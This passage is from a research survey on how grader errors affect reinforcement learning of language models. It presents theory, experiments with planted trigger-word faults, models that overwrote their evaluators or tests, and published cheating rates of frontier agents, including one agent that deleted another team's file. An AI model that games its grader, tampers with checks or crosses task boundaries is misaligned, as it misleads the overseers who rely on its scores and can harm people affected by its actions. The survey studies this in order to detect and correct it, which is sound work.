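For the dish inspector, J was 0.6. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant offset in such a grader's reports has no effect. If p is the probability of a wrong response, then

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. When J is positive, errors slow learning but p still falls to zero. When J is zero, p does not change, and when J is negative, the model gets steadily worse.

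The equation may also explain why false passes can do more harm than false rejections early in training. Suppose J is 0.3 and 80 per cent of responses are wrong. A grader that passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 60 per cent of right ones gives σ = 0.37. Swapping the two error rates raises σ to 0.47 and makes learning about a quarter slower. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

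Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. For a random share of problems, they reversed every test result for every response. The average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without reversals when they did this for up to 20 per cent of problems, and was 2 points lower at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent and above, the score fell sharply. These results are somewhat uncertain. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

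Reversing all the grades in a group is a mild error, because it only changes the sign of each advantage. If it happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the correct one, so it still has the correct sign for any q below one half. Reversing individual test results did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.854 at a rate of 10 per cent.

More computation may not make up for the errors in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on school maths with added errors and varied the number of responses per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more responses. This result does not refute Rad and colleagues' prediction, which is about the limit of endless training, but developers have finite budgets.

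### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer produces the same false report every time the model attempts the problem. Other researchers had reported that models trained on only wrong answers learned nearly as well as models trained on right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4 per cent had to be excluded, mostly because they were right.

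After training with only wrong reference answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, than after training with right ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The wrong answers were a language model's own mistakes, so the model being trained often already gave them. Using random numbers as reference answers was worse still and lowered accuracy below its level before training.

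Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 per cent across five models.

They then tried five modified training algorithms on maths data with half the answers wrong. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points below training on clean data. One adjusts for known error rates, but its formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every problem, so the correct average rate is not enough when the errors follow the model's own mistakes.

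Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which purely random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory predicts no improvement from random rewards, because they have a J of zero. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. Other possible explanations are a side effect of the training algorithm and the model's existing strength. The dispute affects much of the evidence on grader errors, because 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

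### Errors that the model can trigger

A language model can learn to produce outputs that make its grader err. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They planted faults in a perfect grader and trained two models for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved at the first attempt after training. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

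| Grader's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers that are within 10 per cent | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

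The theory of average reports explains why random and triggered false passes have different effects. If the grader passes a random half of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns 0.5 on average and a right one earns 1, so the right answer is still best. A response with the trigger word always earns 1, whether or not its answer is right. The model can cause the false report by using the trigger word, so training optimizes for it, just as Q-learning converges to rigging the camera.

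The theory doesn't predict how low the true accuracy will fall, because every policy that always uses the trigger earns the same reported reward. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends on what else the model does when it uses the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model usually opened with the word and then reasoned as usual. Once almost every response passed, the advantages vanished and learning stalled. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

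A trigger's conditional advantage is the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the model learned to exploit them.

Average reports also do not fully explain how the models learned. When "python" triggered a false pass only half the time, the models did not use it. This was the better strategy in the long run, since they could eventually solve over 80 per cent of the problems. But early in training, when they solved only about 20 per cent, using the trigger would have earned more reward.

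### Models that fooled or altered their graders

The same thing happens with faults that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a language-model judge that was easily swayed by stock phrases. Eventually 94 per cent of the model's responses consisted of one such phrase, with no answer. In another experiment with a judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. The model settled on empty responses within about 170 steps.

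Some models have tampered with the grader. Wu and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, let a small model, Phi-4-mini, overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first attempts failed and it went back to trying to solve the problems, but later attempts succeeded. By the end it cheated in 99.9 per cent of its responses and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. The tampering emerged most readily when rewards for honest solutions were scarce.

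Wu and colleagues then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with cheating, and reduced the advantage of responses that showed it. This cut the cheating rate to 24.9 per cent and raised the share of problems solved to 12 per cent. Suppressing the pattern only while the model wrote its responses left the cheating rate at 72.3 per cent.

In another study from the survey, Khalifa and colleagues gave models tests they could overwrite. Two of eight models learned to overwrite them through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also first trained six models to imitate example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

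### Corrections

It is generally impossible to tell from a model's grades alone which wrong answers its grader accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a result of this kind for language-model training in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, and their result resembles the mirror-image argument about corrupt rewards. They also show that grades alone aren't enough to guarantee fewer false passes without losing right answers. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and using the results to adjust training. If the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the grader's false rewards, it makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely.

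Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler version by switching to the perfect grader at regular intervals. Using it once every 10 steps was enough to overcome most of the harm from faults that had caused a plateau. For the "python" fault, they had to use it every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with a correct answer.

Repairing the grader helps until the model finds another fault. In the experiment with empty responses, retraining the judge on the texts that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search then found other texts that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

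When errors are random, developers can estimate their rates and correct for them, as with the dish inspector. *Noise-corrected GRPO* applies this idea to language models, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in maths. They add that nobody has tested such corrections against false passes that a model can exploit.

### Does limited exploration protect?

If a model never produces the text that triggers a false pass, the fault can't affect its training. Egashira and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote the trigger, "python", during the experiment and learned as if the grader had been perfect.

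Faults that were not planted can also stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied existing mistakes in a published set of unit tests. Wrong solutions that passed the tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B also resisted cheating, even after it had been trained to imitate examples that contained cheating.

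This protection is hard to rely on because it can end without warning. In a study of eight biases planted in judges, models never exploited two of them but discovered the other six after 68 to 478 steps, so a test that stopped at step 60 would have found nothing. Phi-4-mini's early failures would also have looked reassuring. A model can also learn to cheat from a few examples in the text it imitates, even if it would not have found the behaviour by itself.

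A low initial error rate doesn't guarantee good results either. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

A model that explores too little to find an exploit may also fail to find a good solution to a hard problem. Developers want models that search more widely, and Gupta and Joshi report that in one set of logic puzzles, models took shortcuts more often as they reasoned for longer and received more training. The evidence therefore supports limited exploration as protection for a particular model, grader and length of training, but it is risky to assume that the protection will hold when any of these changes.

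### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

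| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

These rates describe finished models, so they don't show how often the models exploited graders during training. They also depend on the tasks. Kouremetis (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1 per cent of successful runs involved cheating. Strict instructions not to cheat, which warned that cheating would count as failure, reduced the overall rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language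 model to monitor its own tests for cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

The theory explains why a model might learn to cheat when cheating earns a higher reported reward, but not why GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats in more than half. The difference could come from their training tasks, their graders or other training against cheating, and the published rates don't show which.

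The theory also does not cover how cheating spreads. The tables in the convergence proofs keep tasks separate, so a false reward on one task could not by itself make cheating look better on an unrelated one. But InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Agents can also pick up cheating without further training. In a November 2026 study reported by Newsroom America, 94 per cent of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only legitimate work.
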